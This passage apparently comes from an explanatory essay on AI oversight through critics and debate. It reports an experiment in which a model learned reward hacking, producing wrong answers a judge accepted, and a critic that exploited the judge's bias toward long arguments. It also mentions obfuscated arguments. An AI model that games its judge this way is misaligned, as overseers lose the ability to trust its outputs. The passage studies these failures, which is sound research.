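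The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure progress. In ordinary training, the judge's rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, because the model was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept, which is known as *reward hacking*. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy.

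The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping that accuracy as training continues matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training.

The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

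The researchers noticed that the judge was biased towards longer arguments and set a word limit to compensate, which amounts to using a small model of the judge's errors. They could confirm that the limit worked because they had the correct answers. A bias towards confident or flattering arguments would be harder to remove with a simple limit, and it could go unnoticed without correct answers to check against.

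Reliable verdicts wouldn't be enough to guarantee an honest AI system either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that the safety argument for debate also needs assumptions about how training converges, how widely the system explores, and whether it can use obfuscated arguments. Obfuscated arguments are so complicated that even an honest opponent can't show the judge where they go wrong.

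### Judgements that nobody can mark

These experiments on assisted judgement all used questions with accepted answers, unlike the question of whether a new road justifies demolishing the houses in its way. Task decomposition can separate the traffic forecasts from the rest of that decision, but the planners would still have to decide how much weight to give the residents' homes.

A debate might help with that part, because one side would have a reason to describe what the residents stand to lose. If the planners then changed their minds, we could say either that the debate had corrected a mistake or that a skilled debater had talked them out of what they wanted. To choose the first, we have to assume that people's views after hearing both sides are a better guide to what they want than their views before.

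This is a sensible normative assumption that many people would accept, and it is easier to test than a complete model of human bias. Researchers could check whether the planners reach the same view with a different pair of debaters, and whether they still hold it a year later. If their view changed with the debaters, it would be a poor guide to what they want. A stable view would be more trustworthy, but it could still reflect a bias that every debate failed to correct.
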